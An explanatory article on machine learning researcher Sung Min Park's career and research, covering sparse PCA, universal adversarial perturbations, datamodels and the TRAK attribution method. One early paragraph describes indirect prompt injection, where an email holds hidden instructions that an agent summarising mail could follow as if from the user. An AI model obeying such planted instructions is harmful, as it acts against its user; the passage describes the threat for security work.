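# The career and research of Sung Min Park

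## Who is Sung Min Park, and how did he reach his present role?

Sung Min Park, who also goes by Sam, is a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind. He studies how a model's training data shapes its behaviour. He is best known for two methods, datamodels and TRAK, for predicting how a model's outputs would change if its training data were different. He developed both with colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he completed a PhD in 2024 under Aleksander Mądry.

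Park's homepage gives his title as Senior Research Scientist and his area as Gemini Security and Privacy, but does not describe his work there. Gemini is Google's family of large language models. A Google DeepMind job advertisement for security and privacy research describes a team that tries to anticipate security problems in Gemini and in Google's agentic products (software that takes actions for a user) and carries its solutions through to the products. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) discusses one such problem, indirect prompt injection. For example, when a user asks an agent to summarise the latest emails, one of them may contain hidden instructions, which the agent could follow as if they came from the user.

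### Education and posts

Park studied computer science at Cornell University, where he worked with Ramin Zabih, a computer vision researcher, and Bobby Kleinberg, who works on the theory of algorithms. The earliest paper on his list, written with Alexander Fix, Thorsten Joachims and Zabih for the 2013 International Conference on Computer Vision, is about learning energy functions. An energy function gives a score that a vision program minimises to decide, for example, which pixels belong to an object. He also lists two pieces of student work from Cornell, one from autumn 2012 on a method for covering as much as possible with a fixed number of sets, and one from spring 2014 on probabilistic inference over permutations.

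Park started out at MIT in theoretical statistics. In his master's thesis under Guy Bresler, *On the Equivalence of Sparse Statistical Problems* (Park, 2016), he showed how to turn any sufficiently accurate solver for sparse linear regression into an algorithm for sparse PCA. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a direction of high variance in data using only a few of the variables. He took leave from graduate school between 2016 and 2018 for military service in South Korea.

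Park interned at Waymo, the self-driving car company, in the summer of 2020. The internship led to a patent, *Region Detection And Geometry Prediction* (Bogun and Park, 2022), which describes a way for a computer to detect regions in a representation of its surroundings. The patent was issued on 26 November 2024, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents 2024*. Park also mentions internships at Dropbox and Google on an older copy of his homepage, but doesn't give the years.

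He gives no date on either copy for joining Mądry's group. The earliest joint paper he lists is from 2021, and the announcement of his talk on 2 February 2022 (the abstract is Park, 2022, in *Datamodels*) describes him as Mądry's PhD student. He was therefore in the group by then, and probably earlier, since papers tend to appear a year or more after a collaboration starts. The dblp list for *Sung Min Park* can mislead readers looking for more exact dates, because it mixes TRAK with papers on electronic circuits. An electronics engineer at Ewha Womans University in Seoul has the same name.

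Mądry's project is part of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). According to CSAIL's page for Logan Engstrom, a frequent co-author of Park's, the project aims to understand the tools of machine learning in a principled way and to make them robust and reliable. Park's work there fits the first aim better than the second, although in 2022 he still described his focus as making the deployment of models more robust and reliable.

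By the end of his PhD, Park was also helping to organise a research community around the topic. In 2023 he ran a workshop with Bolukbasi, Engstrom and other colleagues, *Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (ATTRIB)*, at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The next year he and three others helped create a tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another of the largest. The tutorial notes are *Data Attribution at Scale* (Ilyas, Georgiev and colleagues, 2024).

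Park's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning through the Lens of Data* (Park, 2024), is dated September 2024. The first part presents datamodels and TRAK. The second uses them to compare learning algorithms and for machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had not been in its training set. Ankur Moitra and Antonio Torralba served on the thesis committee with Mądry. The Samsung Scholarship and MIT's Akamai Presidential Fellowship paid for part of the doctorate.

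After MIT, he became a postdoctoral researcher in computer science at Stanford, advised by Tatsunori Hashimoto, Percy Liang and James Zou. While there, he co-wrote *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training a language model to write text that gives a particular target model a chosen property when the target trains on it.

Then came DeepMind, and here too the date is missing. Two stored copies of Park's homepage fall on either side of the move, but the day on which somebody stored a page tells us little about the day on which its owner changed jobs. Their contents help a bit more. On the older copy Park is still a Stanford postdoc, and he already lists a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, which announced its acceptances in January 2025. He must have moved after that. The synthetic data paper,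 from April 2026, might seem to push the date later still, since Thrush and colleagues put all eight authors under Stanford and credit a Stanford grant with part of Park's support. It is weak evidence, though: researchers who change jobs often publish under the affiliation where they did the work. (The newer copy of the homepage has its own leftovers. Park changed his job title there and kept his Stanford office.)

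### The ideas behind the work

A *training set* is the collection of examples a model learns from. For an image classifier, these are photographs, each with a label such as "dog" or "lorry". A *learning algorithm* is the whole procedure that turns a training set into a model. For a neural network, it starts from random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them, using a small batch of examples each time, to reduce the model's errors.

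In Park's research, a *model output* is a single number that somebody wants to explain. It might be the model's loss (a measure of its error) on one photograph, or its margin on that photograph, which is how far the score for the correct label exceeds the scores for the other labels. For a given output and a fixed learning algorithm, this number depends only on the training set, S. It can be written as f(S), where the function f includes the whole training process.

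*Data attribution* means tracing a model's output back to the training examples that shaped it. Ilyas and colleagues list several reasons for doing this, including interpreting models, comparing them and choosing better training data. People may reasonably disagree about which examples "shaped" an output. Park's thesis is on *predictive data attribution*, a version that leaves less room for disagreement. Its aim is to describe the model's behaviour precisely as a function of the training data, so a method is good to the extent that it correctly predicts how the output changes when the training set does.

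As a toy example, suppose the training set consists of four flats and their prices in thousands of dollars. Flats A, B and C are in one town and cost 200, 220 and 300. Flat D is in another town and costs 500. A very crude learning algorithm prices a new flat at the average price of the training flats in the same town. The output to explain is its price for a new flat in the first town, which is (200 + 220 + 300) / 3 = 240.

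*Training Data Attribution*, a 2024 report on research that the Future of Life Foundation commissioned, motivates training data attribution methods with the question of how a model's behaviour would change if someone removed or added data points. A *counterfactual test* answers this directly by removing the chosen examples, retraining the model, and measuring the difference. In the example of the flats, the model's original output is 240. Without C the output falls to 210, so C was adding 30. Without A it rises to 260, and without B to 250, so A was lowering it by 20 and B by 10. Removing D changes nothing.

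Effects like these do not simply add up. Removing both A and B leaves only C in the town and raises the output from 240 to 300, although their separate effects add up to only 30. So testing examples one at a time is not enough to learn the effect of removing a group, and a real training set of many thousands of examples contains far too many groups to test them all.

Training neural networks adds a further complication because it is partly random. Two runs on the same examples can start from different random numbers, process the examples in a different order, and produce somewhat different outputs. The result of a single retraining therefore reflects both the missing examples and chance, so a careful test needs to average over several runs.

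Ilyas and colleagues treat the problem as a case of a classic one from statistics, which they call weighted refitting. Every example has a weight, normally 1, and the question is how the fitted model changes as the weights change. Removing a flat means setting its weight to 0, but values in between are also allowed. If C has a weight of 0.5, the output is (200 + 220 + 150) / 2.5 = 228. This makes it possible to use calculus. At full weight, the output rises by 20 for each unit of weight on C, so a straight-line estimate puts the output without C at 220. The true value is 210, so the estimate is off by 10, but it requires no retraining. Ilyas and colleagues warn that classical methods for weighted refitting run into trouble when applied directly to large-scale machine learning.

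The other approach is to retrain many times on different subsets and look for a pattern. *Linear regression* is the standard tool for this. It finds the weighted sum of some inputs that comes closest to a set of measured results, where "closest" means that the squares of the errors have the smallest total. The inputs here record only which flats were present: let a be 1 if flat A is in the training set and 0 if it is absent, and likewise b and c. Keep D in throughout, run the algorithm on all seven combinations that include at least one of the other flats, and the best fit is

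output ≈ 240 − 30a − 15b + 45c

| Flats from the first town | Output after retraining | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 210 |
| B | 220 | 225 |
| C | 300 | 285 |
| A, B | 210 | 195 |
| A, C | 250 | 255 |
| B, C | 260 | 270 |
| A, B, C | 240 | 240 |

The formula is wrong in six of the seven cases, though never by more than 15. No choice of weights could make it exact, because an average isn't a linear function of a, b and c. The weights are also larger than the effects of removing one flat at a time, because a flat changes the average more when there are fewer others, and the regression includes those smaller training sets too. Still, four numbers give a usable guess for every combination. Park and his colleagues use the term "datamodel" for a formula of this kind, which predicts a model's output from which training examples were included. It is far from obvious that such a simple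 formula should work for a neural network.

There is an obstacle to scaling this up. Ordinary regression needs at least as many measurements as it has weights to find. With 50,000 training examples that means training more than 50,000 models, and with fewer, infinitely many sets of weights fit the results perfectly, most of them useless for predicting anything new. The *Lasso* is a form of linear regression that deals with this by charging for weights. It minimises the total squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, and the effect is to set most of them to exactly zero. In the toy case, a penalty of 48 for each unit of weight changes the formula to

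output ≈ 228 − 15a + 36c

Flat B has dropped out, and A and C count for less than before. This is a loss, since B did affect the price a little. The trade-off is worthwhile when most examples, like D, have almost no effect on the output in question, because a modest number of training runs may then be enough to identify the few that matter. Park already knew the Lasso well before he began working on data attribution. In his master's thesis, he used the accuracy of Lasso-based methods as the standard that a regression solver had to meet.

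## What did he work on before data attribution?

In his master's thesis, Park connected sparse PCA with sparse linear regression, which means predicting one variable from a few of many other variables. His adviser, Guy Bresler, studies which statistical problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time, and how an algorithm for one problem can be used to solve another. Bresler, Park and Mădălina Persu presented the final version of the thesis work, *Sparse PCA from Sparse Linear Regression*, at NeurIPS in 2018.

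### A hidden direction in noisy data

Suppose a researcher measures d variables on each of n people. The variables may all be independent noise with variance 1, or the data may have variance above 1 along a hidden direction that involves only a few of the variables.

The *spiked covariance model* makes this exact. Each person's measurements are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix I + θuuᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, u is a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1, and θ is the strength of the signal. At most k entries of u are non-zero (u is "k-sparse"), and the corresponding variables form the *support*. Variable i has variance 1 + θuᵢ², and variables i and j have covariance θuᵢuⱼ. A researcher may want to detect whether the spike, θuuᵀ, is present, or to find the support.

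If d = 1000, k = 10, θ = 1 and the ten nonzero entries of u are equal in size, then each of those uᵢ² is 0.1. The ten variables in the support have variance 1.1, and any two of them have a correlation of about 0.09 or −0.09, depending on the signs in u. The other 990 variables are noise, and neither the extra variance nor the correlations in the support would be visible in a scatter plot.

With unlimited computing time, one could examine every possible set of ten variables, about 2.6 × 10²³ of them. *Reductions and the Complexity of Statistical Problems*, a set of slides by Brennan and Bresler, states that detection requires on the order of k log d / θ² samples, whatever the method. Efficient methods, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, need on the order of k² / θ² samples, up to logarithms, as long as k² is smaller than d. That is roughly k times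 as much data.

Nobody has proved that this gap is unavoidable. The main evidence that it is comes from a series of reductions from the *planted clique* problem. The problem is to tell whether a graph with N nodes is purely random, with a coin flip deciding whether each pair is linked, or whether someone has also picked K of the nodes and linked them all to one another. Most researchers in the area believe that no efficient algorithm can do this when K is much smaller than √N. If they are right, no efficient algorithm can close the gap in sparse PCA either. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) still cites these reductions, along with lower bounds for two broad families of algorithms.

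### From regression to sparse PCA

The idea of the reduction is that a variable in the support is correlated with the rest of the support, so the other variables help to predict it. A variable outside the support is independent of everything else, and nothing helps. The algorithm therefore treats each variable i in turn as follows:

1. Run any sparse regression solver, with variable i as the thing to predict and all the others as possible predictors.
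2. Compute Qᵢ, the drop in mean squared error. This is the mean square of variable i (the error of always guessing zero) minus the mean squared error of the regression's predictions.
3. Flag the variable if Qᵢ exceeds 13k log(d/k) / n, where log is the natural logarithm.

If it flags anything, the answer to the detection question is yes, and the flagged variables are the estimate of the support.

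Why not just look at the regression's error? Because the error also depends on how much variable i happened to vary in this particular sample, and those fluctuations can easily swamp the small improvement from good predictors. The subtraction cancels most of them. (A reviewer pointed out that Qᵢ is the familiar R² of regression, apart from a rescaling by the sample variance.)

In the example, the best prediction of a support variable gives each of the other nine a weight of about 0.053, with the appropriate sign. This reduces the variance from 1.1 to about 1.053. With unlimited data, Qᵢ would therefore be about 0.047 for variables in the support, or about 4% of each variable's variance, and exactly 0 for the others.

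With a finite sample and 999 candidates to choose from, a solver will find a few that seem to predict pure noise, and the threshold has to allow for that. For one fixed set of k predictors, n times the drop in error follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom, so it is about k on average. But the solver can choose the set that fits best by chance, and a bound that covers every set at once is 13k log(d/k). Bresler and colleagues did not try to minimize the constant 13. They bound the chance that a given noise variable crosses the threshold by (k/d)ᵏ, which here is 10⁻²⁰.

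Such a cautious threshold requires many samples. In the example it is about 599/n, which drops below 0.047 only once n passes about 12,600. Ordinary PCA, which ignores sparsity, would already work by then, since it needs a number of samples of order d/θ², which is 1000 here. The threshold therefore has no advantage for I + θuuᵀ with these numbers, and the result is valuable for how the required number of samples grows. For a spike with equal entries, Qᵢ on the support is about θ²/(k(1 + θ)), while the noise is of order k log d / n. When θ is at most 1, the signal exceeds the noise once n is larger than some constant times k² log d / θ². This matches the rate of the best known efficient methods, up to the logarithm.

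The formal guarantee is that, above this number of samples, the test gives the right answer with high probability. It comes with conditions:

- The solver must return at most k non-zero weights, and its prediction error must be within a constant factor of σ²k log d / n, where σ² is the variance that no predictor can remove. Standard solvers achieve this if no sparse combination of the predictors nearly cancels out, and in the spiked model that is very likely once n exceeds a constant times k log d. One solver that qualifies is the thresholded Lasso, which runs the Lasso and keeps the k largest weights.
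- For detection, at least one entry of u must be reasonably large without containing almost all of the spike, since a variable needs partners to predict it.
- To recover the whole support, every non-zero entry of u must be at least a constant times 1/√k in size.

The proof also assumes that θ is at most 1. The algorithm calls the solver d times. With a fast solver, it takes about nd² steps in total, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is comparable to the number needed to compute the covariance matrix in the obvious way.

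One advantage of Qᵢ over *diagonal thresholding*, an older method, is that the units of measurement hardly matter. Diagonal thresholding keeps the variables with the largest variances, so in the example it would look for variances of 1.1 among variances of 1. Statisticians often rescale every variable to have variance 1, which removes that difference. Rescaling doesn't change the correlations, which Qᵢ depends on. Its value on the support falls only from 0.047 to 0.043, and the number of samples at which it clears the threshold rises from about 12,600 to about 13,900.

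### How well did it work?

The method looked less impressive in simulations than in theory. Bresler and colleagues generated 625 samples with 625 or 1250 variables and θ = 3, which is outside the range that the proof covers. They varied k and averaged over 50 trials. To make the comparison fair, they had each algorithm return its k most likely variables, without any threshold, and measured how much of the true support it had found.

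With the thresholded Lasso as its solver, the new method did better than diagonal thresholding. It also did better than covariance thresholding, which shrinks small entries of the covariance matrix to zero and had the best theoretical guarantees at the time. But it did worse than the truncated power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the covariance matrix and keeps only the largest entries. It also did worse than a 2006 regression-based heuristic by Hui Zou, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani, which has no theoretical guarantee. Bresler and colleagues could not explain the gap. They suspected a different solver might help slightly, although the others they tried gave similar results and ran more slowly.

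They also tested detection, with 200 samples, 500 variables, k = 30 and θ = 4. The Q statistic separated spiked data from noise about as well as diagonal thresholding did, and Minimal Dual Perturbation did a little better than both. When they rescaled the data, Q still worked and diagonal thresholding failed, but Minimal Dual Perturbation and covariance thresholding also worked, so Q had an advantage only over diagonal thresholding, an old baseline.

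Park wrote in his thesis abstract that the derived algorithms achieve state-of-the-art performance and do well on simulated data. The wording in the 2018 abstract is "near state of the art guarantees", which is closer to what the experiments support.

The method that won now also has a broader guarantee. In *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model*, Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) proved that a version of the truncated power method, restarted once from each variable, works for any covariance matrix whose leading direction is sparse and clearly separated from the rest. It needs roughly k² samples, up to logarithmic factors. They list the 2018 reduction among the methods with guarantees only for the simple spiked model, a limitation that Bresler and colleagues had acknowledged. The Q statistic could go wrong outside that model. If two variables off the support are correlated,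 each helps to predict the other, and with enough data the algorithm will flag both.

### What later work made of the connection

Park's thesis has "equivalence" in its title, but the reduction goes only one way. In *Computational Equivalence of Spiked Covariance and Spiked Wigner Models via Gram-Schmidt Perturbation*, Bresler and Harbuzova (2025) define equivalence as requiring efficient conversions in both directions. They proved what they describe as the first equivalence between two well-studied problems in high-dimensional statistics, for a large part of the range of parameters. Their result covers the spiked covariance model and the spiked Wigner model, where the hidden direction sits in a matrix of independent noise, but not regression.

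The 2018 reduction does not show that good regression is hard. A one-way reduction can be evidence of this, because if a good regression solver would solve sparse PCA, and sparse PCA is hard, then good regression must be hard too. But the 2018 reduction only works with about k² samples or more, where sparse PCA is already easy, and the Lasso handles the regressions it sets up well. Kelner, Koehler and colleagues (2024), in *Lasso with Latents*, add that a better solver would not make the reduction work with fewer samples. The other variables explain so little of a support variable that even an exhaustive search over predictors would need about k² samples to detect the effect.

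Kelner and colleagues got around this by making θ negative. The data then vary less along u than in other directions, and when θ is close to −1 they hardly vary along u at all. This means that one combination of the support variables is nearly constant, so each of them is much easier to predict from the others. With k = 10 and θ = −0.95, regression reduces the variance of a support variable from 0.905 to about 0.345, a drop of more than half, compared with 4% in the earlier example with θ = 1. A solver that needed only about k log d samples would detect this drop, and therefore the negative spike, with far fewer samples than any known efficient method needs.

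Buhai, Ding and Tiegel (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps for Improper Learning in Sparse Linear Regression*, independently concluded that efficient sparse regression probably needs about k² samples in general. They describe their reduction as similar to the one from 2018, apart from the negative spike and the fact that the solver no longer has to return a sparse answer. The second change matters because some learning problems are hard only if the answer must have a particular form.

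The strength of this evidence depends on negative-spike sparse PCA being hard, an assumption both teams supported by showing that certain broad classes of algorithms fail. A link to the planted clique problem would be more convincing. *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* (2020) contains one for negative spikes, starting from a variant of the planted clique conjecture, but Buhai and colleagues note that it covers only spikes whose strength shrinks towards zero, and they need one close to −1. According to *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports* (2025), the computational complexity of sparse regression is "still wide open", and for randomly drawn predictors researchers don't even agree on a candidate for a hard case. Park's reduction was a modest contribution that others could adapt once they had found a version of sparse PCA that suited it.

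### Universal perturbations

By 2021 Park was working with Mądry on neural networks. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) studied a weakness of image classifiers in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. Park's co-authors included Kuo-An Wei and Kai Xiao at MIT and Jerry Li at Microsoft Research.

An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes a classifier give the wrong label. An attacker normally computes one for a particular image. A *universal* perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors on a large share of images. Park and colleagues studied targeted perturbations, which push the classifier towards a chosen label such as "bird". To compute a universal one, they took a batch of images and repeatedly adjusted one shared pattern to make "bird" more likely across the batch, while keeping the pattern within a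 size limit. Most of their experiments used ResNet-18, a standard image network, and ten broad classes from the ImageNet collection of photographs.

Ordinary perturbations look like static even when magnified, but in universal ones a person can make out birds, dogs' heads or the outlines of cars. Other researchers had already noticed this, and Park and colleagues tested whether the classifier responded to the same parts of the pattern that people recognise. They cut 64 random square patches out of a perturbation and tried each one alone. The patches that most often produced the target label also looked most like the target. They also shifted whole perturbations sideways and up or down. After a shift of more than eight pixels, the success rate of ordinary perturbations fell to 10%, the level of chance, while universal ones kept some of their effect.

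All this might suggest that universal perturbations contain more of what a classifier needs to know about birds. To find out, Park and colleagues borrowed a design that Andrew Ilyas, Mądry and four others had published in 2019. It works by training a new model on deliberately mislabelled images:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and pick one of the ten classes at random, say "bird".
2. Add a perturbation that pushes an existing classifier towards "bird".
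3. Store the result with the label "bird", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new model on the result, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

Because the new labels are random, they are related only to the perturbations and not to the original contents of the images. If the new model still recognises real birds, the perturbations must have contained something that is also true of real birds.

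With ordinary perturbations, the new model got 74.5% of the test photographs right, but with universal ones it got 23.2%. Guessing would get 10%, and a model trained on the original data got 95.7%. So the patterns that mean more to people were much less useful for learning the task.

Park and colleagues also tried cases in between, by varying the number of images on which one shared perturbation had to work:

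| Images sharing one perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the new model (%) | 74.5 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 34.3 | 21.8 | 19.1 |

Most of the accuracy was lost before recognisable shapes became obvious, at around 64 images, so the perturbations don't simply trade one quality for the other. Using similar images didn't help much. The accuracy was still only 27.1% when all the images behind a universal perturbation came from a single narrow category, such as one breed of dog.

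There are two reasons to be careful with the 23.2%. First, as Park and colleagues discuss, a small perturbation can slightly strengthen features that people also use, such as the shape of a wing. Some of the accuracy may come from those features rather than the subtle statistical cues that the experiment is meant to isolate. Second, a pattern repeated across many images is easy to learn, so a model might pick up the pattern itself, which never occurs in real photographs, and miss whatever useful signal it contains.

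A separate experiment avoids the second problem because it involves no training on perturbed images. Park and colleagues made perturbations for one network and tested them on two others, a ResNet-18 trained from a different random start and a VGG16, which has a different design. For every class, the ordinary perturbations worked on the other networks more often than the universal ones did. If separately trained networks tend to learn the same subtle cues, as Ilyas and his co-authors had argued in 2019, then the universal perturbations relied on fewer of those cues.

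## How did he and his colleagues predict a model's outputs from its training data?

In the example of the flats, seven runs of a crude learning algorithm gave a formula that predicts the algorithm's output from the list of flats in its training set. In 2022, Park and four colleagues at MIT did the same for neural networks in *Datamodels*, using hundreds of thousands of runs. Andrew Ilyas, Park and Logan Engstrom were equal first authors, and their co-authors were Guillaume Leclerc and Aleksander Mądry. The predictions were accurate but took a great deal of computation. TRAK, a year later, was an attempt to get similar accuracy from far fewer trained models.

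### Datamodels

The main test case was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. To build a datamodel for one photograph, x, they did the following:

1. Pick a random half of the training set and train a network on it.
2. Record the network's margin on x, measured against the highest-scoring wrong class.
3. Repeat many times with new random halves.
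4. Use the Lasso to give each training photograph a weight, so that adding up the weights of the photographs in a subset comes close to the recorded margin.

In symbols, the last step finds the weights w that minimise

(1/m) Σᵢ (w · 1ᵢ − f(x; Sᵢ))² + λ‖w‖₁

Here m is the number of networks, Sᵢ is the i-th subset, and f(x; Sᵢ) is the margin after training on it. The vector 1ᵢ is a list of 50,000 ones and zeros that records which photographs were in Sᵢ. The last term is the Lasso penalty, and the constant λ sets its strength.

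They trained 300,000 networks on subsets containing half of CIFAR-10. Training each network took 17 seconds on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so a machine with eight A100s could train them all in about a week. Including networks trained on subsets of other sizes and on a satellite-image dataset, they trained about four million in total.

This would have been hard without FFCV, a library for fast training whose development Leclerc led. By the time of *Datamodels*, small image networks trained so quickly that loading the images could take longer than the computation. *FFCV* (2023) describes how the library removes such delays. The library helps less when the data load quickly anyway, as with text, or when the model is so large that computation takes up most of the training time.

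The team used the same networks for every photograph, since each network has a margin on all of them. One pool of 300,000 networks gave 60,000 datamodels, one for each test and training photograph. Existing Lasso software was too slow or needed too much memory for this, so the team wrote its own. Datamodels fitted without the penalty to 300,000 networks predicted new subsets less accurately than those fitted to 10,000 networks with the best choice of λ.

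To test the datamodels, they drew new random halves of the training set, trained 100 networks on each, and averaged the margins. The correlation between predicted and actual margins, pooled across many photographs, was above 0.99. Some of that correlation reflects how easy each photograph is, since an easy photograph has a high margin whichever half a network trains on. But the linear relationship also held within individual photographs.

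In a harder test, Ilyas, Park and colleagues chose which training photographs to remove, to find how many had to go before networks got a particular test photograph wrong on average. They removed those with the largest positive weights in the datamodel, starting with 10, then 20, 40 and so on, and retrained each time. They then estimated how many removals would bring the average margin to zero, and added 20% to be safe. They did this for 300 random test photographs, and a final round of retraining confirmed the error for over 90% of them.

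Removing fewer than 200 training photographs, or 0.4% of the training set, was enough to flip the model's prediction for half of the test photographs. (This figure is from the paper's introduction. The detailed results have "250 images or less".) For a fifth of the test photographs, removing fewer than 40 was enough, while the best rival method needed over 600. Mislabelling photographs had an even larger effect than removing them, and mislabelling 35 chosen ones flipped half of the test predictions. All these numbers are upper limits, since the search may have missed smaller sets.

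They also compared predicted and actual changes in the margin for removals of 10 to 1,280 photographs, chosen in several ways. The correlation was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for the satellite images. The first test alone would not have justified expecting this result, because the datamodels had been fitted only to random subsets of a fixed size.

The team could also use the weights to find test photographs with near-copies in the training set, because the training photographs with the largest weights for a test photograph usually look like it.

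### TRAK

Training hundreds of thousands of networks is practical when each takes 17 seconds, but not when each is a language model. *TRAK* (2023), short for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel", replaced most of the retraining with a calculation. Park, Kristian Georgiev and Ilyas were equal first authors, and Leclerc and Mądry were coauthors.

TRAK approximates a neural network by a logistic regression, a simple model that estimates the probability of a label from a weighted sum of inputs. Statisticians have long had a good formula for how a logistic regression's output changes when one training example is missing, and TRAK uses a version of it.

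The output to explain is f = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With this choice, the usual training loss, −log p, equals log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), which is exactly the loss in logistic regression. The method has five steps:

1. **Linearise.** Replace the network by a straight-line approximation around its trained parameters. The *gradient* of an output lists how fast it changes as each parameter changes. In the approximation, an example's gradient plays the part of its inputs in a logistic regression.
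2. **Project.** A gradient has one entry per parameter, often many millions. Multiplying it by a random matrix shrinks it to a few thousand numbers while nearly preserving the inner products between gradients, which are what the formula needs.
3. **Take one Newton step.** Newton's method uses the slope and curvature of the loss to jump towards the best parameters. One jump from the old solution approximates the result of refitting without a given example.
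4. **Average.** Repeat this for several models, each trained on a different random subset, to reduce the effect of chance in training.
5. **Threshold.** Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set it to zero if it would cross. With an amount of 0.1, scores of 0.6, 0.05 and −0.3 become 0.5, 0 and −0.2. The reasoning is the same as for the Lasso.

For a single model, before the last two steps, the score of training example i for an output on example z is

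τᵢ(z) = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

Here φ(z) and φᵢ are the projected gradients of the two examples, Φ is the matrix whose rows are the projected gradients of all training examples, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to example i's correct label. The part before the multiplication sign compares the two gradients, giving less weight to directions that many training examples share. The factor (1 − pᵢ) shrinks the score of an example that the model already fits well. Park and colleagues left out two other terms of the Newton formula because those terms made little difference in practice.

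Suppose there are three training examples, each projected gradient is a single number, and φ(z) = 3. In the table below, ΦᵀΦ is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

| Training example | φᵢ | pᵢ | Gradient comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 3 × 2 / 6 = 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 3 × 1 / 6 = 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.8 | 3 × (−1) / 6 = −0.5 | −0.1 |

Example 1 has the strongest match, but example 2 gets the higher score because the model's confidence on it was lower. This confidence factor was later disputed.

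### Measuring accuracy

Park and colleagues introduced the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) to compare attribution methods. For each of many random subsets of the training set, they predict the model's output on a test example by adding up the attribution scores of the training examples in the subset, then retrain the model on that subset to get the true output. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and true outputs, averaged over many test examples.

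For example, three subsets might have predictions of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 and true outputs of 2.0, 1.1 and 1.4. From highest to lowest, the predictions rank 1, 2, 3 and the true outputs 1, 3, 2. The differences in rank are 0, 1 and 1, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × (0 + 1 + 1) / (3 × 8) = 0.5. Because the correlation depends only on order, the linear formula for the flats would score 0.96 even though it is wrong in six of its seven combinations, as it puts only one pair in the wrong order.

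In their own tests, Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the training set and averaged the five models' outputs. TRAK predicted these averages about as well as datamodels did, using on average over 100 times less computation. Older methods that used equally little computation did much worse.

TRAK's predictions were still far from perfect, with an LDS of 0.355 on CIFAR-10 using 100 separately trained models. The abstract's claim that TRAK works with "only a handful of trained models" holds up fairly well, since the score was 0.329 with 100 saved states from five training runs. TRAK with 100 models was about as effective as datamodels with 50,000 at finding training photographs whose removal flips a prediction.

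Because TRAK needed less computation, they could also study other kinds of model, including CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They removed the 400 training pairs that TRAK ranked highest for a given image and caption, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained the model. The similarity it assigned to the image and its caption fell by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 most similar pairs instead reduced it by 0.11.

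### The language model test

TRAK at first seemed to fail a test on FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues. The benchmark contains short texts, each with a list of the facts it expresses, and questions about those facts. Park and colleagues trained mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, further on the texts and kept the questions that it could answer only after this training. An attribution method then had to rank the texts for each question, ideally placing those that state the relevant fact first.

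The measure was mean reciprocal rank. A method scores 1 on a question if the highest-ranked correct text comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. TRAK averaged 0.42, far above the 0.09 of TracIn, an older method that compares gradients. But BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the model, averaged 0.77.

To test whether the model learned facts from the texts that state them, Park and colleagues removed texts and repeated the training, for 50 questions and with eight models. Removing the texts TRAK selected cut accuracy by 34%. According to the text of the paper, accuracy fell by 10% without the texts BM25 selected and by 12% without the texts that state the fact. The bar chart in the conference version seems to show 12% and 16.5%, respectively. With either set of numbers, removing TRAK's selections had at least twice the effect.

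They considered three explanations for TRAK's low score on the benchmark. Some of the benchmark's lists of facts may be wrong, though they doubted that such errors could explain so large a difference. The model may also combine facts. For example, "The largest pyramid is in Giza" and "Giza is a city in Egypt" together answer a question about the pyramid's country, but the benchmark counts neither as a correct source. Finally, the model may learn from the form of a sentence, so that a text about Bulgarians helps it to call a person from Korea "Korean". They concluded that finding a text that supports an answer is a different task from finding the texts that caused the model to give it, and that the low score was due to a flaw in the benchmark rather than in TRAK.

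The removal test supports the distinction, but it is weaker evidence that TRAK is entirely free of fault, since a method can find some influential texts and still miss others.

### Later tests of TRAK

Park and colleagues acknowledged that TRAK requires a differentiable model and depends on how good its straight-line approximation is. They expected the approximation to keep working for larger models. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analysed the errors mathematically and found that the approximation and the random projection can both introduce large errors, while the Newton step adds little error. TRAK can therefore rank training examples quite differently from their true order of influence, but it still separates examples with a large influence from those with a small influence. The paper's main theorems cover only models with fewer parameters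 than training examples, which excludes many modern networks.

Recent evidence from language models is less favorable to TRAK. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, on invented facts, which it could have learned only from known texts. TRAK recovered about 90% of the right texts when each fact appeared in one text, but under 10% when each appeared in 50. When they added irrelevant texts in the same format as the questions, the figure fell to nearly zero, while keyword search still did well.

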